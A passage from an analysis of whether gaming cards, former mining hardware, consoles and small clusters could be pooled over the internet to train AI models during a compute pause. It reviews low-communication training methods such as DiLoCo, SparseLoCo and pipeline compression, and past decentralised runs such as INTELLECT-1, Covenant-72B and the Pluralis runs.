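Bitcoin miners own a lot of equipment, but none of it can train a neural network. Its chips compute only one function, a hash called SHA-256, which turns any piece of data into a short code. Nobody can reprogram them to multiply matrices, so they add zero H100-equivalents to the count. A miner could reuse the building and the power connection, but would have to install AI chips, which a pause would cover if the cluster was large enough to require registration.

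Ethereum was different because people mined it on ordinary graphics cards. That ended on 15 September 2022, when the network switched to a system in which owners of the currency, rather than miners, confirm transactions. Nobody counted the cards, but we can estimate a range from the network's total speed, which was roughly 900 trillion hashes a second in the last weeks of mining. Matching that speed would have taken about 15 million RTX 3070s, at about 60 million hashes a second each, or 30 million older Radeon RX 580s, at about 30 million each. The true number of cards is somewhat lower than a mix of the two would imply, because specialised machines did part of the mining.

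Thirty million RX 580s would provide less training compute than 15 million RTX 3070s, about 200,000 H100-equivalents compared with 600,000. The RX 580 was good for mining Ethereum because the hash depended mostly on how fast a card could read its memory, and the RX 580 did that well for its price. But it has no matrix units, and its peak speed is under a hundredth of an H100's. At best, the whole mining fleet would equal 4% of the industrial stock at the start of 2026.

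Some miners moved to smaller currencies, but mining these paid far too little to support all the cards that had mined Ethereum. Others sold their cards second-hand, mostly to gamers, and a few companies started renting out computing power. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud provider, began as an Ethereum miner but has long since switched to data-centre chips. Two versions of the RX 580 still appeared in about 1% of machines in Valve's September survey, and some of those cards may well have mined Ethereum. The estimate of gaming cards already includes any former mining cards now in home PCs, so adding the full mining fleet would count them twice.

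The cards that stayed in their racks also have slow connections, which would slow down training. Miners often attached six or more cards to one cheap motherboard, each through a cable with a single data lane, where a gaming PC would use eight or sixteen. Mining worked fine this way because it moves very little data between card and motherboard. An owner could fix the problem by moving the cards into better machines.

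### Consoles and phones

Consoles and phones add up to a lot of compute if one considers only the number of units and their peak speed. Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5s, each with a peak speed of about 21 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, for a total of 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world's roughly five billion smartphones would add another 5 million if their graphics processors average one trillion FLOP/s, which is only a guess.

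Very little of this console hardware is usable. A PlayStation runs only software that Sony has approved, so a pool would need Sony's cooperation or a way to break the security on millions of consoles, which Sony could then fix with an update. Earlier consoles were more open. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s, which at the time let owners install Linux. Sony removed that option the same year. Governments worried about consoles could therefore address most of their concerns by talking to Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo, without regulating owners.

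Phones have more basic limits. A phone shares a few gigabytes of memory among the processor, the graphics and every open app, and it slows down when it gets hot. Many newer phones contain a separate AI processor with a high advertised speed, but it is designed to run trained models with low-precision numbers, not to compute gradients. A training project would need hundreds or thousands of phones to match one H100 even in theory, and would have to coordinate them over home or mobile connections.

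Steam also includes PCs and Macs with no separate graphics chip. Apple's M2, the most common built-in processor on the September list, reaches about 7 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, less than a fifth of the average gaming card. Some expensive Macs can hold large models in shared memory, which makes them useful for running AI but not fast at training it.

### Which idle hardware is exempt

Whether a chip is idle doesn't decide whether it is exempt. A gaming card that sits idle 22 hours a day is exempt because its owner is a consumer. An AI chip waiting for electricity in a large data centre is also idle, but its owner would have to register it, so a pause would cover it. During a pause nearly all industrial chips would be idle, and inspectors would have to make sure they stayed idle.

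The main gap is industrial hardware outside large sites. Universities, small companies and hobbyists own servers with a few AI chips each, and these are exempt if they fall below the registration threshold. In Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.4 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. As an illustration, assume that a tenth of those chips sit in clusters too small to require registration and that each chip equals one H100. Together they would match the computing power of 8.5 million average gaming cards, with far better memory and faster links inside each server. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would exempt much more of this hardware than MIRI's threshold of 16.

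The second gap is older chips, because Buterin's lock would work only on new ones. If manufacturers had begun fitting the lock in January 2026, the 15 million H100-equivalents already sold would still have been about a third of the stock that December and about a tenth a year later, assuming growth continued as before. The lock would gradually cover most of the world's AI compute, but the number of unlocked chips would fall only as they broke or their owners scrapped them.

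Those older chips could also spread. A data centre that replaces its hardware can sell the old chips, and a buyer who takes eight of them may be too small for any register. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, has about a third of an H100's speed, which makes it faster than almost any gaming card, and comes with 40 or 80 GB of memory. By the same growth rate, the world's entire stock at the start of 2024 was about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a small part of today's industrial stock but equal in computing power to 35 million average gaming cards. A government that wanted to limit leakage could start by requiring anyone who resells these chips to record the buyers.

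## Experiments: what slow connections and small memories cost

Compared with AI chips in one building, gaming cards in separate homes have less memory and must communicate over slow internet connections. Researchers have found ways around both problems since 2023, but they tested most of these methods on data-centre chips.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how slow the ordinary training method would be if nodes exchanged every update over household connections. Its example is training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, over connections that upload at 60 megabits per second.

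1. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
2. At 32 bits per number, the gradient fills 21.5 trillion bits. Each node has to send that much and receive that much, so one update moves 43 trillion bits.
3. At 60 megabits per second, this takes about 8 days.
4. Repeating it 235,000 times takes about 5,000 years.

Memory is a separate problem. At 16 bytes per weight, training a model with 70 billion weights takes 1,120 GB, which would fill 70 gaming cards with 16 GB each before they stored any intermediate results. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would fill 671 of these cards.

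### Training longer between exchanges

The simplest remedy for slow links is to exchange less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind adapted an older idea for training one model on many people's devices and called the result DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training. It works as follows:

1. Every node starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each node trains alone for H steps, typically between 30 and 500.
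3. Node m subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its total change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The nodes exchange these changes and average them.
5. They use the average as if it were a gradient to update the shared weights. This step includes momentum, which means that it carries over part of the direction of earlier updates.
6. Every node copies the new shared weights and starts again.

Step 4 is the only one that uses the internet, so the nodes send H times less data than in ordinary training.

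In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) started with a 150-million-weight model that had already trained for 24,000 steps, and trained it for another 64,000 on eight nodes that exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training that used the same compute and data but exchanged updates at every step.

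DiLoCo beat the ordinary run partly because the ordinary run combined the eight nodes' data into one very large batch, which makes each token less useful. With the normal batch size and eight times as many updates, ordinary training lowered perplexity to 14.72 but took eight times as long. Adding more nodes to DiLoCo helped little. Going from eight nodes to 64 used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

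For a small model, DiLoCo makes a home connection fast enough. Suppose an RTX 4090 trains a model with a billion weights at 40% utilisation, using the same batch size per node as the 2023 experiment. 500 steps would take about 6.6 hours, and sending a 2-gigabyte update over a 60-megabit connection would then take less than five minutes.

But every node has to hold the whole model, and DiLoCo adds eight bytes per weight to the 16 that ordinary training needs, because it also stores the old shared weights and their momentum. A PC can keep this extra data in its main memory, but the other 16 bytes still limit a 24 GB graphics card to a model with 1.5 billion weights. For anything larger, each node must be a small cluster. Sixteen H100s, the registration threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, have 1,280 GB of memory in total, just enough for the 70-billion-weight example. DiLoCo by itself is therefore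 more useful to owners of small unregistered clusters than to gamers.

### Sending smaller updates

In the original DiLoCo, nodes send the whole update at once and sit idle until the others' updates arrive. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronised the fragments in turn, which spread the traffic over time. Nodes kept training while a fragment was in transit, then merged it into their own weights. The nodes also rounded each number to four bits before sending it.

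The researchers tested the method with two nodes on a model with a billion weights and up to 250 billion tokens of text. The final loss, the average prediction error, was 2.45, the same as in ordinary training, although the nodes exchanged 400 times less data. They calculated that over a 1-gigabit link, the run would take 1,097 hours with ordinary training and 8.75 hours with the streaming version, compared with 6.75 hours if the link were infinitely fast. However, a 1-gigabit link is about 17 times as fast as Epoch AI's figure for household uploads, and the test used far fewer nodes than a pool would have.

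The three changes also depend on one another. *Streaming DiLoCo* recommends letting an update arrive up to five steps late. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried this delay on a model with 1.5 billion weights without dividing the model into fragments, and training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. This is probably because merging a whole model late disturbs training much more than merging a few layers late.

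Rounding shrinks every number in an update, but a node can save more by leaving most of them out. In the *Streaming DiLoCo* experiments this clearly reduced quality. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, largely solved the problem with a method called SparseLoCo:

1. A node calculates its change in weights as in DiLoCo, and adds 95% of whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds.
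2. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the largest few in each block, for example 128, or about 3%.
3. It rounds those to two bits and sends them together with their positions.
4. It saves everything else for the next round.

Sarfi and colleagues think earlier attempts failed because DiLoCo's momentum kept repeating the few large changes that had been sent, until they dominated training. They removed the momentum and found that the saved leftovers had much the same effect. Each position now takes about 6.6 bits after compression and the number itself takes two, so positions make up most of each message.

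The next table gives their results for eight nodes training a model with 512 million weights on 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged updates every 15 steps.

| Method | Size of one update | Number of exchanges | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3% of the numbers | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
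| SparseLoCo, sending 0.8% of the numbers | 5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training when it kept 3% of the numbers in each update, and each node sent about 900 times less data. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the same steps in a public run with 72 billion weights.

However, sending less data and sending it less often don't combine perfectly, because a node that has trained alone for longer has more changes to send. When nodes exchanged updates every 100 steps instead of every 15, SparseLoCo did best sending 25% of the numbers, and its loss still rose to 2.82.

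### The penalty for more nodes

All these methods get worse as the number of nodes grows, because each node trains on a smaller share of the data and drifts further from the others between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this most carefully in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They used DiLoCo to train models of seven sizes on one, two, four and eight nodes, with exchanges every 30 steps, and searched for the best settings for each combination. With eight nodes, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion.

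Even these small differences in loss take a lot of compute to make up. Charles and colleagues found that in ordinary training the loss is roughly proportional to N⁻⁰·⁰⁹⁵, where N is the number of weights. They increased the training text in proportion to N, so compute grew in proportion to N². By this formula, making up a 1.1% difference in loss takes a model 12% larger and 25% more compute. Making up a 3.9% difference takes more than twice the compute.

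Epoch AI concludes from the same data that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a pool of eight needs about 1.5 times as many FLOP for the same result. If every doubling of the number of nodes adds the same percentage, about 14%, a pool of 10,000 needs six times as many, though Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula in which loss depends on both model size and the number of nodes. By that formula, the pool of eight needs about 1.6 times as many FLOP, and the pool of 10,000 needs nearly 9 times as many.

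Ten thousand nodes is 1,250 times as many as the eight used in the largest of those tests. Charles and colleagues used eight nodes only for models of up to 2.4 billion weights. They trained models with 4 and 10 billion weights on at most four nodes, where the loss was 0.2–0.3% higher than in ordinary training.

Sarfi and colleagues trained their 512-million-weight model on up to 32 nodes. The table shows SparseLoCo's best result across all compression levels. Ordinary training reached 2.69.

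| Steps between exchanges | Method | Loss, 8 nodes | Loss, 16 nodes | Loss, 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | DiLoCo | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 15 | SparseLoCo | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 50 | SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | DiLoCo | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |
| 100 | SparseLoCo | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

The penalty in these results rises faster than in Epoch AI's extrapolation, which implies that going from eight nodes to 32 takes about 1.3 times the compute. If the formula of Charles and colleagues also holds for this model, offsetting DiLoCo's increase in loss would take about 1.5 times the compute with exchanges every 15 steps, and 2.3 times with exchanges every 50. The conversion is rough because the two groups used different training text, and the penalty would probably be smaller for a larger model. Even so, a factor of six for 10,000 nodes looks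 optimistic if each node holds its own copy of the model and rarely exchanges updates.

A large pool would also have trouble dividing up the work. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows only with about the cube root of the number of nodes. Going from eight nodes to 10,000 would increase the batch about 11-fold and shrink each node's share by a factor of about 110. Nodes would finish their steps much sooner and have to exchange updates correspondingly more often.

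Downloads also get slower as the pool grows, because in the internet version of SparseLoCo every node fetches every other node's update. With 10,000 nodes and 17 MB updates, each node would have to download about 170 gigabytes per exchange, which would take almost four hours at 100 megabits per second. A central server could add up the updates and send out one combined version, but a government could find that server and shut it down.

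### Machines that differ, stall or disappear

Members of a home pool would own different cards and switch them off without warning. In DiLoCo and its streaming version, all nodes must synchronise on the same schedule, so one slow machine delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this requirement. A central synchroniser collects a fragment of the model from whichever nodes are ready, waits briefly for others, and averages what it has received, giving more weight to nodes that have processed more text. A node that drops out copies the current state of the model when it returns.

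The Google team compared training across eight such nodes with ordinary training, using models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, and found about the same quality at each size. With 16 nodes, a model with 2 billion weights did slightly worse. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the method spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

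Another of the team's experiments resembles how a pool could use idle hardware, such as gaming PCs while their owners sleep. Four nodes trained all the time, and up to twelve more joined and left to imitate a day-and-night cycle. The extra nodes cut training time to 62% of what the first four would have taken alone, with no clear loss of quality. Twelve extra nodes could not have saved much more, since they were available for only half of the training work.

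But these nodes were groups of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In a test that mixed two generations of TPU, the slowest nodes were 18% behind the fastest, and the team artificially added a further 10% variation. Among consumer GPUs, an RTX 4090 is more than five times as fast as an RTX 4060. In a real test across four US regions, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, 33 to 83 times the household upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

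### Splitting a model across machines

If a model is too big for one card, its owners have to split it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) explains why the usual technique for very large models won't work over the internet. The technique divides individual layers among chips, so the chips that share a layer have to exchange data every time the model uses it. Data centres connect such chips with links approaching a terabyte per second.

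A less demanding technique is to arrange the machines in a line, called a pipeline, and give each one a few whole layers. The first machine runs its layers on a batch of text and passes its results, called activations, to the second, and so on. Gradients then travel back along the line. Each machine exchanges data only with its neighbours and stores only its own layers, so even a small card can help to train a huge model. However, the line breaks if any machine is missing.

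Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, dealt with this by building temporary pipelines. Several machines can do each part of the work, each batch takes a partly random route through them, and the system moves machines to wherever others have failed. They trained a language model with a billion weights shared across its layers, which would have had about 13 billion without sharing. They used rented T4s, small data-centre cards that the cloud company could take back at any time, with connections below 200 megabits per second. A T4 has 16 GB of memory, so the test was closer to home conditions in memory than Google's was.

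Slow links in a pipeline delay larger models less, a pattern that Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. For each token, a machine sends the next one a list of n numbers, the activations, where n is the width of the model. A layer consists mostly of tables with n rows and a similar number of columns, so the work per token grows with n². If developers double the width, each machine sends twice as much data per token but computes for four times as long, so it needs a connection only half as fast.

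Even so, pipelines usually need more bandwidth than a home connection provides. If a 70-billion-weight model with a width of 8,192 were split across seventy 16 GB cards, a card with the average speed of 40 trillion FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation, could process about 2,700 tokens a second. For each token, it would send 16 kilobytes of activations forward and 16 kilobytes of gradients back. This adds up to about 700 megabits per second, nearly 12 times what the 60-megabit connection can upload.

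Pluralis, which wants to train large models on consumer hardware, has worked on compressing this traffic. Compressing it is harder than compressing updates because each layer works on the previous layer's output, so errors accumulate from layer to layer. The company's method, originally called Protocol Models, restricts the activations to a small set of possible directions that all machines know in advance. A machine then sends only a few coordinates instead of thousands of numbers. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) report compression of up to 99%. They trained models with billions of weights on low-end graphics cards over 80-megabit connections, and the models learned as well per step as they did in a data centre with 100-gigabit links.

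At 99% compression, the 700 megabits in the example fall to 7, which most home connections can handle. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) already describes this kind of training as well established, citing a public run that used the compression. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one run. Unlike DiLoCo, though, the method addresses both the memory and the bandwidth problem.

Splitting the model should also reduce the penalty for more nodes, which depends on how many copies of the model drift apart. If seventy cards shared each copy, 10,000 cards would hold about 143 copies instead of 10,000, and the penalty on Epoch AI's curve would be about 2.6 instead of 6. None of these experiments tested the combination at anything like that scale, and a pool would still have to keep every group running as cards joined and left.

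### How close the tests came to home conditions

| Experiment | Largest model in the main tests, weights | Hardware and connection |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 400 million | No slow link; the researchers counted exchanges |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | Slow links simulated |
| DiLoCo scaling tests by Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | TPUs; training times modelled for links of 10 gigabits and above |
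| SparseLoCo | 2 billion | Timed on H100s with a 300-megabit limit, using a 512-million-weight model |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | TPUs; failures simulated |
| Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions | 12 billion | Real links of 2–5 gigabits between data centres |
| SWARM | 1 billion, shared between layers | Rented T4 cards, under 200 megabits |
| Protocol Models | Billions | Low-end graphics cards, 80 megabits |

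The simulations are still good evidence about model quality, because a model trained with an exchange every 100 steps comes out the same whether the exchange takes a second or an hour, provided that the nodes wait for it. The simulations are weaker evidence about training speed, because they leave out dropped connections and owners who start a game in the middle of a step.

Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth won't limit the size of decentralised runs any time soon. It suggests, for instance, that a pool exchanging updates every 100 steps could train a model eight times larger than an earlier public run did by rounding the updates to four bits and sending only a quarter of the numbers. Sarfi and colleagues tested nearly this combination, with even stronger rounding, on eight nodes. They reached a loss of 2.82, about what ordinary training would reach with 2.7 times less compute. So a slow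 connection may not prevent a large run, but the run needs more compute to reach the same loss.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less communication

The training described so far teaches a model to predict text. Developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the work is generating answers, and the machines that do this don't calculate gradients. They need only a copy of the weights and a problem, and they send back text.

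A 10,000-token answer takes up a few tens of kilobytes. For a model with 32 billion weights, a 16-bit gradient takes up 64 gigabytes and would take more than two hours to upload at 60 megabits per second. The machines that generate answers have to download new weights from time to time, and these also take up 64 gigabytes, but home connections usually download faster than they upload.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating answers while new weights download, using a version of the model that is typically two to five updates old. Generation also takes more chip time than one would estimate from its FLOP count, because a chip producing one token after another spends much of its time reading weights from memory.

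Epoch AI's main example is INTELLECT-2, a public run in which more than 800 nodes helped improve an existing 32-billion-weight model. Its developers threw out groups of answers that all had the same score, since the model can't learn anything from them. They therefore had to generate more answers for every update, and the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as the ones updating the weights. About four-fifths of the compute could therefore come from machines with slow connections.

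Generation also needs less memory, because the machine doesn't have to store gradients and running records. At 16 bits per weight, the 32-billion-weight model takes up 64 gigabytes instead of 512. That is still too much for any single gaming card, but rounding the weights to four bits cuts it to 16 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte card with some room for working data. The rounded model gives slightly different answers from the model being trained, so the developers would have to check that the model being trained still learned properly from those answers.

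This method can't produce a capable model from scratch, and it works best on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. But during a pause, people could start from an open model they had already downloaded. Updating a 32-billion-weight model takes 512 gigabytes of memory, which would fit on seven H100s, fewer than half the number at which registration begins in MIRI's draft. Gaming cards elsewhere could generate the answers. The draft's rule on networked machines would cover those cards too, if inspectors noticed the connection.

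## Training runs and volunteer networks that have used the internet

Several companies have trained models over the internet since 2024. Most participants supplied data-centre chips, often rented by the hour, so those runs mainly show what small industrial clusters could do during a pause. Two runs by Pluralis used mostly home graphics cards, so they are directly relevant to the exemption, but they were much smaller than the biggest runs on rented chips.

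### Runs on data-centre chips

INTELLECT-1 was the first large training run over the internet. The company Prime Intellect trained this 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens in late 2024, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The run lasted 42 days and used up to 14 nodes of eight H100s each, in five countries on three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*).

The nodes trained alone for 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates. When all the nodes were in the United States, an exchange typically took 103 seconds, so the chips spent 4% of their time waiting. When the nodes were spread around the world, an exchange typically took nearly eight minutes, and the chips spent 17% of their time waiting. The best links between nodes ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, far faster than an ordinary home upload connection. The run continued when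 single nodes dropped out, but when 4 of 12 dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, released in early 2023 and trained on the same amount of text, got 35.1%, and its successor LLaMA2-7B, trained on twice as much, got 45.3%. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of compute. So the slow connections probably didn't reduce the model's quality much, and it was weak mainly because the run was small.

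Thirty sponsors, including the AI company Hugging Face and some people known only by their online handles, paid for the computers. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people couldn't connect their own machines and could contribute only by renting H100s that Prime Intellect had selected, for around $20 an hour.

In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes for INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run in which most machines only generated answers. The model was slightly better at mathematics and code than QwQ-32B, the open model it started from. The company then trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster, which suggests that developers still prefer one when they can get it.

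Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents the company's Psyche network as a way for anyone to help train large models on underused hardware. But only approved participants could join the network's biggest run, Consilience 40B, and each had to hold the whole 40-billion-weight model. That takes 640 gigabytes at 16 bytes per weight, which rules out gaming cards.

Consilience processed 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. But it scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven standard tests that the developers of Covenant-72B ran on both models, and its 24.2% on MMLU was no better than guessing. The version they tested came from an unfinished project with different training text, so training over the internet may not explain the low scores. Still, a pool that reaches a given number of FLOP won't necessarily produce a model as capable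 as that amount of compute would suggest.

Covenant-72B, from 2026, is the largest training run over the internet by compute, at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant was expected to supply at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so a single participant would have exceeded the registration threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. An average of 17 participants contributed to each update, with a maximum of 20, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

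Communication took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, or about 5.5% of the time. The developers measured this with connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Some homes have connections that fast, but the participants' servers were well beyond consumer hardware.

The project paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for AI work. A validator decided who deserved payment by applying each update to small samples of text and measuring how much the prediction error fell. It gave a negative score to anyone whose update reduced the error more on random text than on their assigned text, since that suggested copying.

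The 5.5% does not include the work lost to this checking. About 24 participants submitted updates in an average round, but only 17 of those updates went into the model, so almost a third of the submitted work was wasted. Some of this surplus was deliberate, because the developers wanted spare participants ready to replace anyone who left. Even though participants were paid, the developers had to extend the training schedule midway because participation was lower than they needed.

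Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, a model with 65 billion weights trained on an ordinary cluster. Covenant-72B did worse than both on four of the seven tests, mostly ones of everyday reasoning. After further training for conversation, it solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, while K2's chat version solved 79%. LLaMA-2 dates from July 2023, so the most expensive internet run of 2026 produced a model roughly equal to an open one almost three years older.

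A later run had more weights but did very little training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-weight model split across 48 A100s in five US data centres, with neighbouring parts of the model always in different places. Typical upload speeds were above 850 megabits per second. The chips trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one building, and exchanging weights took another 22 minutes after every 100 minutes of training.

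Macrocosmos, the company behind the run, stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. Developers usually want at least 20 tokens per weight, or 2 trillion for this model, which would take seven years at the run's speed of 9,000 tokens a second. The result is still relevant to a pause because each participant needed so little hardware. One A100 rented for $1.25 an hour, while a server good enough for Covenant-72B cost about $50 an hour. The 48 A100s together equal about 15 H100s, just under MIRI's threshold.

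### Runs on home cards

Pluralis first publicly tested training on consumer hardware in 2025, splitting a 7.5-billion-weight model across participants' machines. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the run involved more than 1,700 consumer GPUs and 303 active participants over slightly more than three weeks. The model's loss fell in line with a data-centre comparison, but it was trained on only 36 billion tokens, fewer than five per weight. The training took about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which two H100s at 40% utilisation could have done in about the same time.

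The number of cards is therefore a very poor guide to the size of the run. The 1,700 probably includes every card that took part at any point, and most participants seem to have contributed little. Only 78 contributed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 at peak speed can perform in under two hours.

The software also worked poorly on home machines and connections. Many participants had less than 100 megabits per second, and some nodes averaged their updates with only a tenth of the nodes they were supposed to reach. The system initially gave new machines work first to measure their speed. Because slow machines kept joining and leaving, this delayed the whole run until the developers moved new machines to the back of the queue.

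The second run went much better. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model called Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. This took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, 16 times as much as the first. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the final loss was close to that of a data-centre run.

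Avraham and colleagues estimate that the pool was 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster. Their figures imply a utilisation of about 22%, compared with 34% for the cluster, and a combined peak speed equal to that of about 41 H100s. Pluralis itself operated some of the pool's machines.

Part of the improvement came from requiring faster connections. Avraham and colleagues tested connections of 50, 100 and 200 megabits per second, found that exchanges failed more often at the lower speeds, and set the requirement at 200. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second, so a large share of gamers with a good enough graphics card would have been excluded because of their broadband.

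At the same pace, the pool would take just over four years to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model, and about five months to reach the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing one.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Compute, FLOP | Hardware | Average speed, in H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s | 42 |
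| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants' servers | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 servers with at least 8 B200s each | about 170 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | 10 |
| Pluralis, first run | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs | 2 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 19 |

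Smaller volunteer projects include CrowdGPT, whose developer released *Crowd-v1* in 2026 for people to train together. The model has about 657 million weights, which start as random numbers.

A government could have stopped either of Pluralis's runs, although the company calls them permissionless. In the second run, a single service run by the company admitted every machine, assigned it a part of the model and issued it a temporary digital credential. The company's own machines also did the averaging. If Pluralis had shut these down, the run would have stalled. But Pluralis has published the code, so a group in another country could start its own pool, which would be harder to stop if nobody knew who ran it.

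Open pools are also easy to sabotage. In June 2025, Macrocosmos launched a 15-billion-weight run that anyone could join, and it collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks. The check in Pluralis's first run confirmed only that participants were running the right code, and Snewin describes it as weak. A government that couldn't find a pool's members could join the pool itself and send in bad updates. Covenant-72B's scoring system would catch the crude ones, but more work would be wasted.

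### What has persuaded people to contribute

Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, had over two million devices in spring 2020, more than a thousand times as many as any of these runs. Epoch AI gives its peak speed as 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for March 2020. Most of the difference is probably because the project published two kinds of figure, one of which converts work on graphics cards into the equivalent on an ordinary processor.

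Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at the higher speed would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. This assumes that all the machines could train full-time, which they couldn't.

That peak came because people wanted to help find drugs against the coronavirus during the pandemic, and participation fell when the excitement passed. Joining was also easy. About 1.4 million of the devices were ordinary processors, and each worked on its own piece of a simulation, so a slow connection hardly mattered.

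A pause is unlikely to inspire anything similar. Buterin would trigger his pause in an emergency, when many people would be frightened of AI and public-spirited people would probably support the pause. Some people would still join a pool because they object to governments controlling computers or believe that AI should be open. They could recruit openly, since Buterin's pause restricts hardware and doesn't forbid pooling. But volunteers of this kind have so far managed only small projects. *Protocol Learning* describes one in which they trained a small language model in 22 days, a job that would have taken a single server with eight older data-centre chips over three months.

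Bitcoin mining, which pays its participants, has attracted far more equipment than volunteer networks have. Epoch AI values the mining machines and the buildings that house them at about $30 billion, based on one mining company's costs and the speed of the whole network. It estimates that the same sum would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

During a pause, though, nobody could legally spend the money that way. $30 billion would buy 60 million gaming cards at $500 each, more than manufacturers ship in a year. Ethereum is a closer precedent than Bitcoin because its miners used millions of graphics cards.

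A pause could easily create a financial motive to train a better model, because such a model would become more valuable if the best ones stopped improving. A company, a government or a group of cryptocurrency investors might pay people to train it. Paid recruitment can be fast. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*, an enthusiastic article about Bittensor, reports that 128 strangers' machines joined one training run within minutes for a small payment in Bittensor's currency. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that startups also offer to pay gamers for their idle PCs, although they want the PCs for running models and haven't proved that the business is profitable. A pool with a rich backer could recruit through the same channels.

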